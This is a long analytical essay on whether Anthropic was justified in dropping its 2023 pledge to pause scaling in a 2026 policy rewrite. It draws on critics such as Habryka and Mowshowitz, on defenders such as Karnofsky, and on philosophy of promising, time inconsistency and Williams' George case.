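Dario Amodei's *race to the top* is an argument that the benefit of staying is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls it a "middle way" between careful people refusing to build AI, which would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. He wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety.

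In his November essay, Amodei explains how this is supposed to work. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Even rivals that don't care about safety could respond this way if they care about hiring.

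Competition for researchers could plausibly spread safety practices between labs, but it favours practices that job candidates can see and rivals can copy easily. A rival can publish a risk report to attract a researcher, but it is much less likely to give up a profitable model for the same reason. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a motive to praise whatever practice it values, so rivals may get an exaggerated impression of how much candidates care about it.

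Amodei also concedes that *x* is above zero. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Kaplan's claim that Anthropic added no risk is hard to reconcile with this. Amodei believes the company's record vindicates the strategy overall, though he doesn't quantify either effect.

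The answer can change when the facts change. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn almost endlessly about those dangers from current models, and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later Anthropic was delaying its next training run while Google was releasing new Gemini models. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker.

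The delay is weak evidence against the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that a lab which has decided the race is better with it taking part can never decide not to race. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A lab with a lead of several months can also lose six weeks of it and still be racing.

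### Every lab can make this argument

If Anthropic can justify going ahead because others will, so can every other lab. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lack a robust commitment not to release AI they consider highly dangerous.

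Marginal-risk reasoning makes the problem worse. Suppose five labs can each release an equally dangerous model. The first release adds 2 points of risk and each later one adds 0.1, so all five add 2.4 points in total. Each lab can truthfully say that its release adds only 0.1 points, given the other four releases. Those claims add up to 0.5 points, so no lab takes responsibility for the other 1.9. Even the first lab to release can make this argument if it expects a rival to release a similar model within a few months.

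All five labs have done the arithmetic correctly. If a lab can't influence the others, holding back would save only 0.1 points. But an agreement among all five would save 2.4, so a lab that takes consequences seriously has to count seeking one among its options and put real effort into it. The old escape clause at least required that a rival had passed the danger threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to cross it first, even when the risk it adds is not small.

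Defenders can answer that a bad argument from one lab doesn't refute a good one from another. In the worked example, the lab lowers risk by a point because it is safer than the companies that would replace it. Not every lab can be safer than its replacements. If a lab has weaker safeguards than its rivals, its practice adds risk, and by the same calculation it should leave. But no lab will describe itself that way, so outsiders need a way to tell which labs are right.

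### The estimator profits from the answer

The people who estimate *x* also gain if it turns out to be small. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News. In its prospectus, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Habryka thinks the senior employees who defended the old policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions.

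This can distort the result even if nobody lies. If reasonable values of *x* run from 0.2 to 5, a company can choose 0.5, defend it sincerely, and never see the evidence that would prove it wrong. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger said he might have predicted Anthropic and OpenAI better by assuming that many of their people resembled the circle around Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He meant, among other things, that they were prone to excuse broken promises with shallow utilitarian reasoning. The comparison is harsh, but a consequentialist should take the worry seriously, because biased estimates lead to bad consequences.

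One response is to demand a safety margin. If a lab suspects it underestimates *x* by a factor of three, it should stay only when its estimate is below a third of a point.

Another option is external review, which Karnofsky supports but considers risky. A reviewer who judged the company unfairly would have a lot of credibility, and Anthropic would find it hard to respond in public about confidential details. He is also concerned that reviewers may not be independent, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community, and employees' donations could become a major source of money for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

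Hostile outsiders have noticed this too. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, points out that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. It adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a reason for caution, though METR's November review did criticize Anthropic.

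A more basic limit is that reviewers mostly examine the lab itself, when they most need to know how its competitors would respond. With enough access, they can judge how dangerous a lab's models are and how well its safeguards work. But they can't learn from Anthropic's files what xAI would do if Anthropic stopped.

### Saying in advance what would justify a pause

A lab could also state beforehand what evidence would change its mind. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how he would find out that it isn't. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes a critic who found no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to halt.

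Karnofsky said in February that he might turn his private document into a public piece. He doubts that anyone can write reliable conditions for a pause, since so much depends on the political situation and on which evidence people will find convincing. That doubt counts against promising a pause under fixed conditions, but much less against publishing the conditions as a forecast. Anthropic could revise the forecast openly, and publishing it would still make it harder to change the conditions unnoticed.

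The current delay is an easy place to start. Anthropic could publish how far it expects each rival to advance by the time training begins, and whether it expects any of them to slow down too. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with what happened. A few such comparisons would show whether the company tends to exaggerate how quickly others take advantage of its restraint, though they would not establish *x*.

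### Rivals respond to what a lab does

Arguments against pausing often treat rivals' behaviour as fixed. But Amodei's own strategy, the race to the top, works only if other companies react to what Anthropic does. If a lab counts those reactions when it estimates the benefits of staying, it must also count them when it estimates the benefits of slowing down.

Rival labs do respond, at least to steps that demand little of them. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the call to slow down. Nobody knows whether rival labs would match a long pause.

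Karnofsky considers these reactions but expects the wrong ones. He argued in February that the situation was not a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. His evidence was that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, but rivals would do that in a prisoner's dilemma too. To rule out a prisoner's dilemma, he would have to show that those companies would also reject a pause that bound everyone, and the endorsements in September are some evidence against that.

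A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models this kind of uncertainty. In the account given by The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, two players race, and the outcome depends on four things:

- how far apart they are
- how much the winner gains
- how bad it would be to lose control of the AI
- how sure they are that there is a prize at all

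The values determine which of four cases applies: both sides pause, both race, both would rather pause but each fears that the other won't, or the leader pauses and the one behind rushes to catch up.

A unilateral pause could do good in the third case, if the other side can verify it, and would probably backfire in the fourth. Labs have some influence over which case they are in. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe enough, and a bigger prize for the winner makes agreement harder. Publishing convincing evidence of danger therefore makes a pause more workable, and telling investors that the winner will take everything makes it less workable.

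Labs can also influence what governments are willing to do. Karnofsky cited the lack of political will as a reason for the rewrite. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that the labs help to create political will, and that Amodei had spent years telling the public a pause wasn't worth considering. In November Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". If his opposition makes a pause less feasible, he can't treat its infeasibility as wholly independent of what he does.

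### Consequentialists who want Anthropic to stop

Judging decisions by their consequences doesn't require defending the labs. Habryka, who approved of dropping the old policy, also thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause. He doesn't base this on the broken promise. He thinks stopping only because of its policy would make Anthropic look like a company that had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold back everyone else.

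Other critics accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals but still believe it does more harm than good. They argue that it added a strong competitor to the race and drew people who worry about AI into building it. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3, which helped convince other companies that larger language models were worth the money. In terms of the worked example, these critics think *x* is well above 1.

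Some of them also think the example leaves out the possibility that governments will feel less need to act if the public trusts a careful lab. Suppose a strict law would remove 5 points of risk, and the lab's good reputation lowers the chance of such a law by 20 percentage points. Expected risk then rises by 1 point, which cancels the entire benefit of the lab's safer practice, even without counting the effects of faster racing.

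Mowshowitz argues more narrowly. He agrees that Anthropic's example pulls others towards better practice, but he considers even Anthropic's standards too inadequate to justify a faster race to superintelligence. He also points to an option between leading and leaving. Since Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, Anthropic could give up some influence in exchange for less acceleration. The company seems reluctant to make that trade. In a list of complaints included in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

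## The case for holding labs to their word

People who want AI labs to keep their promises have two separate reasons. The first is duty. A promise gives other people a claim on whoever made it, and those who relied on it have the strongest claim. The second is the consequences of a general policy of keeping or breaking one's word. Defenders of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite mostly looked at the consequences of a single decision instead.

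These reasons support different complaints against a lab that breaks a promise. If duty is what matters, the lab owes something to particular people, even if breaking the promise made the world safer. If the aim is to keep promises useful, others should penalize the lab, though it may owe nobody in particular.

### What Anthropic gained from its pledge

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, put the duty case to Anthropic's staff after the company dropped its commitment to pause. He asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told all its staff. He thought the whole point of a commitment was that people could rely on it when the environment was unfavourable. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said Anthropic and its staff had used the old policy to:

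- dismiss and undermine critics
- recruit people who were worried about safety
- argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments had more appetite for harder regulation

He also thought it plausible, though he couldn't confirm it, that the company had used the policy to attract safety-conscious investors.

If he is right, Anthropic got something in exchange for its promise: critics dropped objections, recruits turned down other jobs, and officials may have passed up a chance to legislate. That would give them a stronger complaint than disappointment. On a similar principle, American courts sometimes enforce a promise made outside any contract if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, though they can limit the remedy to what fairness requires.

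Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who supported the new policy, answered the points one by one. He expected that critics had sometimes been dismissed. He said the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, although talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered a lot more, and he regretted whatever part he had played. He wouldn't discuss internal fundraising but noted that the company's Series A, an early investment round, came well before the policy.

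Thomas disagreed about regulation. He said the voluntary commitments were meant to make similar rules easier to pass by showing that the commitments worked. In his view, they failed partly because political will changed and partly because nobody could set sensible thresholds years in advance. He considered discovering the threshold problem a kind of success, since a failed voluntary policy is easier to drop than a bad law.

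Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of these policies, gives Thomas some support. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, so at least one prominent supporter wasn't using them to argue against laws. But Christiano also thought Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready in time, so he evidently expected the pledge to affect what the company did.

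Thomas's concessions are more credible because he works for Anthropic and likes the new policy. But he conceded less than Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for. He maintains that the company has followed its published policies, and that people should criticise it loudly if it ever doesn't.

### What employees told people

Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to one so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka had been asking because he thought the company had already broken a promise not to advance the frontier. Many employees denied that it had, but they told him the scaling policy was different, an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. Some also said that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were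 ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

Outsiders can't check those conversations, so much of the argument has centred on a public one. In 2023, a critic wrote online that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the critic clearly hadn't read the policy and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". He quoted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

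Habryka cited this exchange in 2026 as typical of how employees had treated sceptics. Hubinger replied in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been rejecting a claim about the text. He said the text did specify where the lines were, and that whether Anthropic might later move them was a separate question. He had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation. Since that now looked extremely unlikely, he thought people should put less faith in them.

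Habryka replied that the critic had written "actually". Someone who asks when a company would actually pause wants to know what the company will do, and a document the company can rewrite doesn't settle that.

Hubinger's narrow reading fits the words he was answering, and in the same 2023 thread he accepted that the commitment to pause was relatively weak. But he thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Hubinger's forecast makes little sense unless he expected the company to keep those requirements once they became burdensome. Mowshowitz reported that the market's probability had fallen to about zero after the rewrite. Thomas thought that Habryka was right in general but that this quotation was a bad example.

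Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, saw the dispute as partly about the meaning of "commitment". He suggested that anyone who had used the word should either have fought the change or now say openly that they decided to break the commitment.

### Who relied on the pledge

A commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that many people had relied on the promise to pause and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that this was at least partly true, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans as a result. He couldn't recall seeing such a case himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

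Ruben Bloom, a critic who works on LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When the company abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became the new reason. His account shows that Anthropic's staff used the policy to reassure people, but he doesn't say that he changed any plans because of it.

Habryka says he often spoke to people who thought it important to build powerful AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. If his account is accurate, these people chose a strategy partly because they believed a security pledge that Anthropic later withdrew.

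His largest claim is that around 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into plans built on conditional commitments. Many people joined METR or the similar Apollo Research because they expected their tests to supply the "if" in if-then commitments. Others in the discussion thought he was overstating this. Karnofsky replied that the enthusiasm for testing came before if-then commitments, and that tests are useful without them.

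None of this identifies anyone who took a job at Anthropic only because the company had promised to pause. Thomas's answer about recruitment suggests that such people exist. They may have little reason to come forward, especially if they still work there and own shares.

Some of the harshest critics never relied on the pledge. Habryka says he repeatedly warned employees that Anthropic would change its strictest security requirements before it had to meet them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any confidence in the policy. Neither can complain that Anthropic misled him about pausing, so they have to argue on behalf of those it did mislead or argue from consequences.

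Another question for the duty view is who could have released Anthropic from its promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. The company's board approved the rewrite, but it couldn't release Anthropic on behalf of recruits, critics and officials. No one could have gotten consent from all of them either, which is a good reason for a company to be careful about what it promises the public.

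### Why a promisor may not simply recalculate

The philosopher John Rawls explained in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) how someone who cares about consequences can still take promises seriously. He distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. People should judge the practice of promising by its consequences, which are good because it lets them plan around one another. But it does this only if those who make promises give up the right to reconsider each one on its merits.

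Rawls compared promising to baseball. Someone can argue that the game would be better with different rules, but a player can't use that argument to justify a move while playing. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise and says only that breaking it was best on the whole hasn't understood what a promise is.

Rawls accepted that someone might be excused from a promise if keeping it would have extremely severe consequences, or if the circumstances everyone had assumed no longer held. He denied only that the practice of promising gives people a general licence to do whatever seems best.

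Karnofsky asked people to judge the rewrite on its merits. Under Rawls's account, that is the right way to judge a proposed rule but a poor defence for breaking a promise. Anthropic had a better defence, which was that the political circumstances it had assumed in 2023 had disappeared. Under Rawls's account, that excuse would be valid if people had understood the promise to depend on those circumstances, but Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that they hadn't understood it that way.

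### Whether pure calculators can make promises

D. H. Hodgson went further in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that people who always did whatever had the best consequences, and knew this about one another, couldn't make useful promises at all. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15: Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

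1. A promise is useful only if the listener expects the speaker to keep it.
2. A pure calculator keeps a promise only when doing so has the best consequences.
3. Keeping it has the best consequences only if the listener is counting on it.
4. The listener has reason to count on it only if the speaker already has reason to keep it.

Each person is waiting for the other, so neither has a reason to start.

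The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had assumed, without saying so, that his calculators knew only what he had told them. Real people also know how others have behaved. If people have usually kept their promises, a listener has reason to expect the next one to be kept. That expectation gives the speaker a reason to keep the promise, much as drivers keep to the right because everyone else does.

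Lewis's reply shows how people who decide by weighing consequences can still make credible promises, but that credibility depends on their record. The reply works best when the listener's expectation is enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile. A pledge to pause is a harder case, because a lab may judge that pausing would do more harm than disappointing everyone who expected it.

Peter Singer offered another way out, suggesting that a promise from someone who decides by calculating consequences could be an honest prediction. The speaker now thinks the action will be best, expects to do it, and realises that others will plan accordingly. One objection, in MIT OpenCourseWare's handout, is that this hardly differs from saying "I'll do it if I still think it best", which gives the listener much less to plan around.

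Anthropic's new policy is closer to Singer's predictions than to ordinary promises. When Thomas wrote that the company was "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka replied that the right word was now "intending". Predictions still have some value, especially if Anthropic explains its reasons and outsiders can check them. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do if it changes its mind about what is best.

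### A pledge worth making and worth breaking

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A commitment worth making in advance can look worth breaking when the time comes to keep it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in 1977. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It could say that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this will build anyway.

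The government in that example ends up with houses on a flood plain even though it is neither selfish nor stupid and does what is best at each point. *Rawls’ Two Concepts of Rules and the Time Inconsistency Problem* connects this problem to the distinction between a practice and an action within it. A government that could bind itself to a rule would do better than one that decided each case well.

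Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's pledge to pause does the world 10 units of good if others believe it, because rivals copy it and governments take the danger more seriously. There is a 40 percent chance that the lab will have to honour the pledge, and honouring it would do 15 units of harm, because careless rivals would take the lead.

| What the lab does | What others expect | Average value |
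|---|---|---|
| Pledges, and pauses if necessary | It will pause | 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 4 |
| Pledges, but won't pause | It will pause | 10 |
| Pledges, but won't pause | It won't pause | 0 |
| Makes no pledge | Nothing | 0 |

The pledge is worth making if the lab will keep it. But when it falls due, the lab has already had the benefit, and pausing would bring a loss of 15 units and no further gain. A lab that recalculates at that point will break the pledge. If everyone can predict that, nobody will believe the pledge in the first place, and the world loses the 4 units it could have had.

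The second row has the highest value, but it requires other people to be wrong. A lab may get away with this once. If no one then believes its later pledges, and each would have been worth 4, the lab loses 16 over four pledges, slightly more than the 15 it saved. So even a calculating lab has a reason to keep its word if it expects to make enough pledges in future. This reason weakens as AI becomes more powerful, because a lab that thinks the next few years will decide everything doesn't expect to need its reputation for long.

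Outsiders can give labs another reason to keep their pledges by punishing them for breaking one. Karnofsky relied on a mild version of this in 2023, when he hoped that companies would work hard on safeguards because falling short of their own standards would be embarrassing. Habryka's position that Anthropic was right to drop the policy but should still answer for it follows from the same reasoning. If people excuse a lab whenever breaking its pledge seems right at the time, they excuse it in exactly the cases the pledge was meant to cover. Punishment might also discourage labs from making pledges, but that is a separate question.

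Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the rewrite as an attempt to work out which firm commitments had the most leverage. Habryka answered that a company can't learn this by trying out firm commitments, since a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm.

If the chance of having to pause were 70 percent, the expected loss would be 10.5, more than the pledge's value of 10, and the lab should never have made the promise. Even when a pledge is worth making, one with an escape clause can be better than an absolute one. Suppose the 40 percent consists of a 30 percent chance of a situation where pausing means a loss of 10 and a 10 percent chance of an emergency where it means a loss of 30. The average loss is still 15. An escape clause for the emergency would lower the expected loss from 6 to 3. If it also made the pledge a little less impressive, reducing its value from 10 to 8, the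 net value would be 5, compared with 4 for an absolute pledge. The clause works only if others trust the lab not to call every difficult situation an emergency.

### Integrity for consequentialists

Christiano's essay "Integrity for Consequentialists" (2016) proposes a way for an individual to avoid this trap. He thinks people should consider the consequences of being the kind of person who would make a given choice, as well as the consequences of the choice itself. Others can often guess fairly well how someone will behave, and they use those guesses to decide whether to cooperate. Someone who would break a promise under pressure therefore loses their cooperation long before the pressure arrives.

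Recruits, critics and other labs would have given Anthropic much less credit if they had known in 2023 that finding the politics unfavourable and the safeguards too hard would lead it to drop its promise to pause. By Christiano's test, that loss of credit counts against dropping the promise, even though Anthropic had already received the credit by 2026.

Critics see a company that abandons a promise when keeping it becomes a burden. Karnofsky sees one that admits a mistake early and replaces a bad policy with a better one, and he thinks the world needs more companies like that. Both descriptions fit the rewrite, but the critics' description is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the next pledge, because it is easier to predict whether a pledge will become a burden than whether it will turn out to be a mistake.

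Philosophers also disagree about whether a good disposition justifies everything that follows from it. David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is rational to have. Parfit (2001) disagreed, citing cases where it is useful to be known as someone who carries out threats, however disastrous, but still irrational to carry out a disastrous threat once it has failed. Similarly, it may have been good for Anthropic to be a company that would pause, and still be bad for it to pause. Habryka's position is consistent with this.

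Judging by consequences also gives critics a reason to look beyond the lab that promised most. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, points out that if promises matter because they assure others of good behaviour, people must have a duty to make a promise whenever keeping it would do the most good. He presents this as a problem for utilitarians because it seems to demand far too many promises, but such a duty is less absurd for an AI lab. Someone who faults Anthropic for destroying a useful pledge should also fault xAI if it could have made a similar one and never did. On the view that a lab's duty comes from others relying on its promise, xAI owes nothing here because it made no promise for anyone to rely on.

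### Should a lab keep a foolish promise?

Hardly any critic wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. They concede less by this than they seem to, because a promise can require a large sacrifice without being foolish. The pledge to pause was always going to require one when it fell due, and people valued it for that reason. It was foolish only if pausing would have failed to help the people it was supposed to protect.

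Karnofsky thinks it was foolish in this sense. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against governments by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equally drastic, and he didn't think such a slowdown would be good for the world. But this doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to keep its promise, because it had promised to have the safeguards or stop, and it could still stop.

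If the promise was foolish, much of the blame belongs to the people who made and defended it. Habryka says he told employees for years that no company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers while working at that speed. He says they dismissed this and told him to defer to Anthropic's security chief, who they said was confident. Anthropic also can't easily use its rivals as an excuse. According to a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first version of the policy said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

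A lab in this position can reasonably refuse to do something harmful, but it still owes an honest explanation of why it made the promise, and it should put right what it can for those who relied on it. Thomas's admission of poor judgement is a start on that explanation, while Anthropic's announcement explained much less.

### Does a right to revise cancel the claim?

Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, but so are nearly all promises. People make them without having to, and owe something afterwards.

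A more serious defence is that Anthropic reserved the right to revise its policy. Karnofsky says he always thought of the first policy as a version that the company would improve, and that his other big projects had changed almost beyond recognition. The commenter who raised career decisions had also expected changes, but thought Anthropic would adjust its safeguards as it learned more and keep the rule that it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

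Habryka offered a comparison with his own site, LessWrong. Suppose a user worries that the site might share private messages, and Habryka replies indignantly that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later, he uses a clause that lets him change the policy, and sends the messages to strangers. The user would have good reason to feel deceived, even though the clause was there all along.

The comparison is persuasive about the indignant reply but less so about the policy. Nobody has a good reason to publish a user's messages, while Anthropic had at least a serious argument for its change. Revising the policy was also harder than editing a web page. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. He says the idea that "we can revise anytime" isn't "remotely accurate".

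The right to revise weakens the claim, because someone who read the whole document couldn't reasonably treat the pause as guaranteed. But readers could reasonably expect Anthropic's staff not to make a revision sound less likely than it was. Habryka drafted a statement he thought Hubinger should have made in 2023, saying that the company promised only to announce changes and pass them through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that people should count on nothing else. Anthropic kept that much smaller promise. A lab that wants credit for keeping only the smaller promise should describe its commitment that way while it is recruiting.

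### Is early notice a defence?

Anthropic changed its policy before the strictest safeguards fell due, which Mowshowitz and others counted in its favour. But it gave staff far more warning than the public, who learned of the change when Anthropic published it. Thomas says that from January 2025 staff had wide access to early discussion of a policy like the new one, and that near-final drafts were even more widely visible for at least three months. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the new policy only "very recently".

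In May 2025, Anthropic published a version of the old policy that still contained the promise to pause. The company hadn't yet decided to drop the promise, and Thomas doubts there was a single moment of decision. But anyone who accepted a job offer that summer because of the promise would have wanted to know that a senior colleague was working to remove it. OpenAI handled this better in August 2026, when it said it was rewriting its safety framework even though it didn't yet have a new one to publish.

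Notice of a policy change helps most when people can still reverse the decisions they based on the old policy. An employee who joined in 2024 could leave in 2026, having lost some time but probably gained valuable shares. A rival that had copied Anthropic's policy could revise its own. Officials who settled for voluntary commitments in 2023, if any did so because of Anthropic, can't go back to the political conditions of that year. A lab could reduce the problem by promising a notice period, for example by applying any weaker rule only to models it starts training at least six months after the announcement. This would be a small burden for a lab that really is changing its policy well before it needs to, and it would prevent a lab from dropping a rule just before a release that the rule would have blocked.

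## The view that some risks may not be imposed at all

A lab could keep every promise in its safety framework, take slightly more care than its rivals, and still expose billions of people to a risk of death that they never agreed to. Some critics therefore think arguments about consistency and consequences both miss the main point. They also object to grading labs against one another. Mowshowitz has remarked that reality does not grade on a curve. If controlling a superintelligent AI takes a certain level of care, a lab that takes less will fail, even if it is more careful than every other lab.

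### A fixed line

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, defended this view on the site in 2025, in an exchange with Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Pace accepted that the consequences might look better if Anthropic raced than if it stopped. He still thought it was wrong to race towards something likely to cause human extinction, and he saw no principle that would permit Anthropic to do so and forbid everyone else. He wrote, "I draw a hard line around killing me and my friends", so he would ask a company to stop even if it said someone else would otherwise do the killing.

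Pace's reasons are partly about consequences. He thinks people can't foresee most effects of their actions, so rules against lying or murder protect them from arguments that look sound but turn out badly. He supposes that Sam Bankman-Fried, if asked how FTX could have avoided its collapse, might talk about deals he should have handled differently. Pace would say that Bankman-Fried shouldn't have taken his customers' deposits. Nanda replied that this only shifts the disagreement from actions to rules, since people can also dispute which rules have the best consequences. That's true, but a company will find it harder to bend a rule that covers everyone than an estimate about its own next release.

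Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In 2026 he called building a product that massively endangers everyone "an incredibly evil sort of thing to do by default". He thinks that to begin to justify it, a lab would have to raise the loudest possible alarm and do dozens of other things. Anthropic's home page has no large banner warning the public in plain terms and asking people to write to Congress. Bensinger gives the company no credit for being more candid than an ordinary corporation, because ordinary corporations don't endanger everyone.

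Advocates of a long pause also argue that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable and will have very little time to learn once it exists. Another forum critic appealed to ordinary engineering ethics, under which nobody should keep releasing a technology if their own chief executive gives it a double-digit chance of causing extinction. The view that such a risk may not be imposed at all therefore depends on an estimate of its size, since hardly anyone would hold that view if the risk were one in a billion.

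### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, invented a case much like the choice facing a worried AI researcher. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and a family to support, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that if George refuses, the research will continue anyway, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder. He is offering George the job partly to keep this other chemist out.

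Williams wrote that a utilitarian would say George should obviously accept, and he thought this was the wrong answer. Utilitarians hold people responsible for whatever they could have prevented, so George's decision depends on what his rival would do. Williams thought each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. He thought it absurd to expect George to set aside convictions he has built his life around because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense that it separates him from his convictions.

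George's case gives critics of the labs less support than they might want. Williams said such considerations don't solve dilemmas by themselves, and he paired George with Jim, a botanist who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills the other himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. Anthropic's defenders could say the company is in Jim's position, because everyone is already in danger and it can reduce the number of deaths. But the captives were begging Jim to accept, and nobody has made a comparable request on behalf of the world's population.

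George's integrity is also his own concern, not the victims'. Williams himself remarked that the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity. His argument can explain why a researcher may turn down a job at a frontier lab, but not why the people at risk would have a complaint against those who accept.

A lab's position also differs from George's in a way that matters to consequentialists. Williams doubted that George would set a precedent, since he wasn't a public figure and others had probably made up their minds. A frontier lab acts in public, and its rivals react to it. So a lab can't assume that its refusal would change nothing, as the older chemist assumed of George's.

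### Investing in a lab one fears

Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and now funds AI safety work, faced a similar choice over money. He invested in Anthropic's first funding round although he fears what AI labs may build, and critics often ask him why. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly.

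Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, declined an invitation to invest in the same round, which valued Anthropic at $1 billion. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in its favour. One commenter argued that early backers were harder to replace than Tallinn assumed, because many of the first employees joined a company that safety-minded people appeared to endorse. Tallinn accepted that pointing to such investors might have helped Anthropic recruit, but he doubted that his refusal would have made the world obviously better.

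Tallinn nevertheless called the criticism fair from the perspective of *functional decision theory*, which says people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. One investor who refuses may change nothing, because another will take his place, but if every worried investor refuses for the same reason, the lab may lose money and its reputation for safety.

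Dai, whose work helped start this family of theories, warned against basing a fixed line on them, although they seem to offer a good foundation for one. He said he was very confused about how to apply them in practice. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethics and their trust in others, so he suspects that very few others make choices that correlate with his, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". He relies on standard game theory and common-sense ethics instead.

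Joe Carlsmith raised a related problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025. A lab that stops can't assume it is choosing for all labs, because some developers say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Those developers aren't reasoning in the same way and won't stop for the same reasons, so decision theory gives Anthropic little reason to expect that its own restraint would extend to them.

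### What would count as consent

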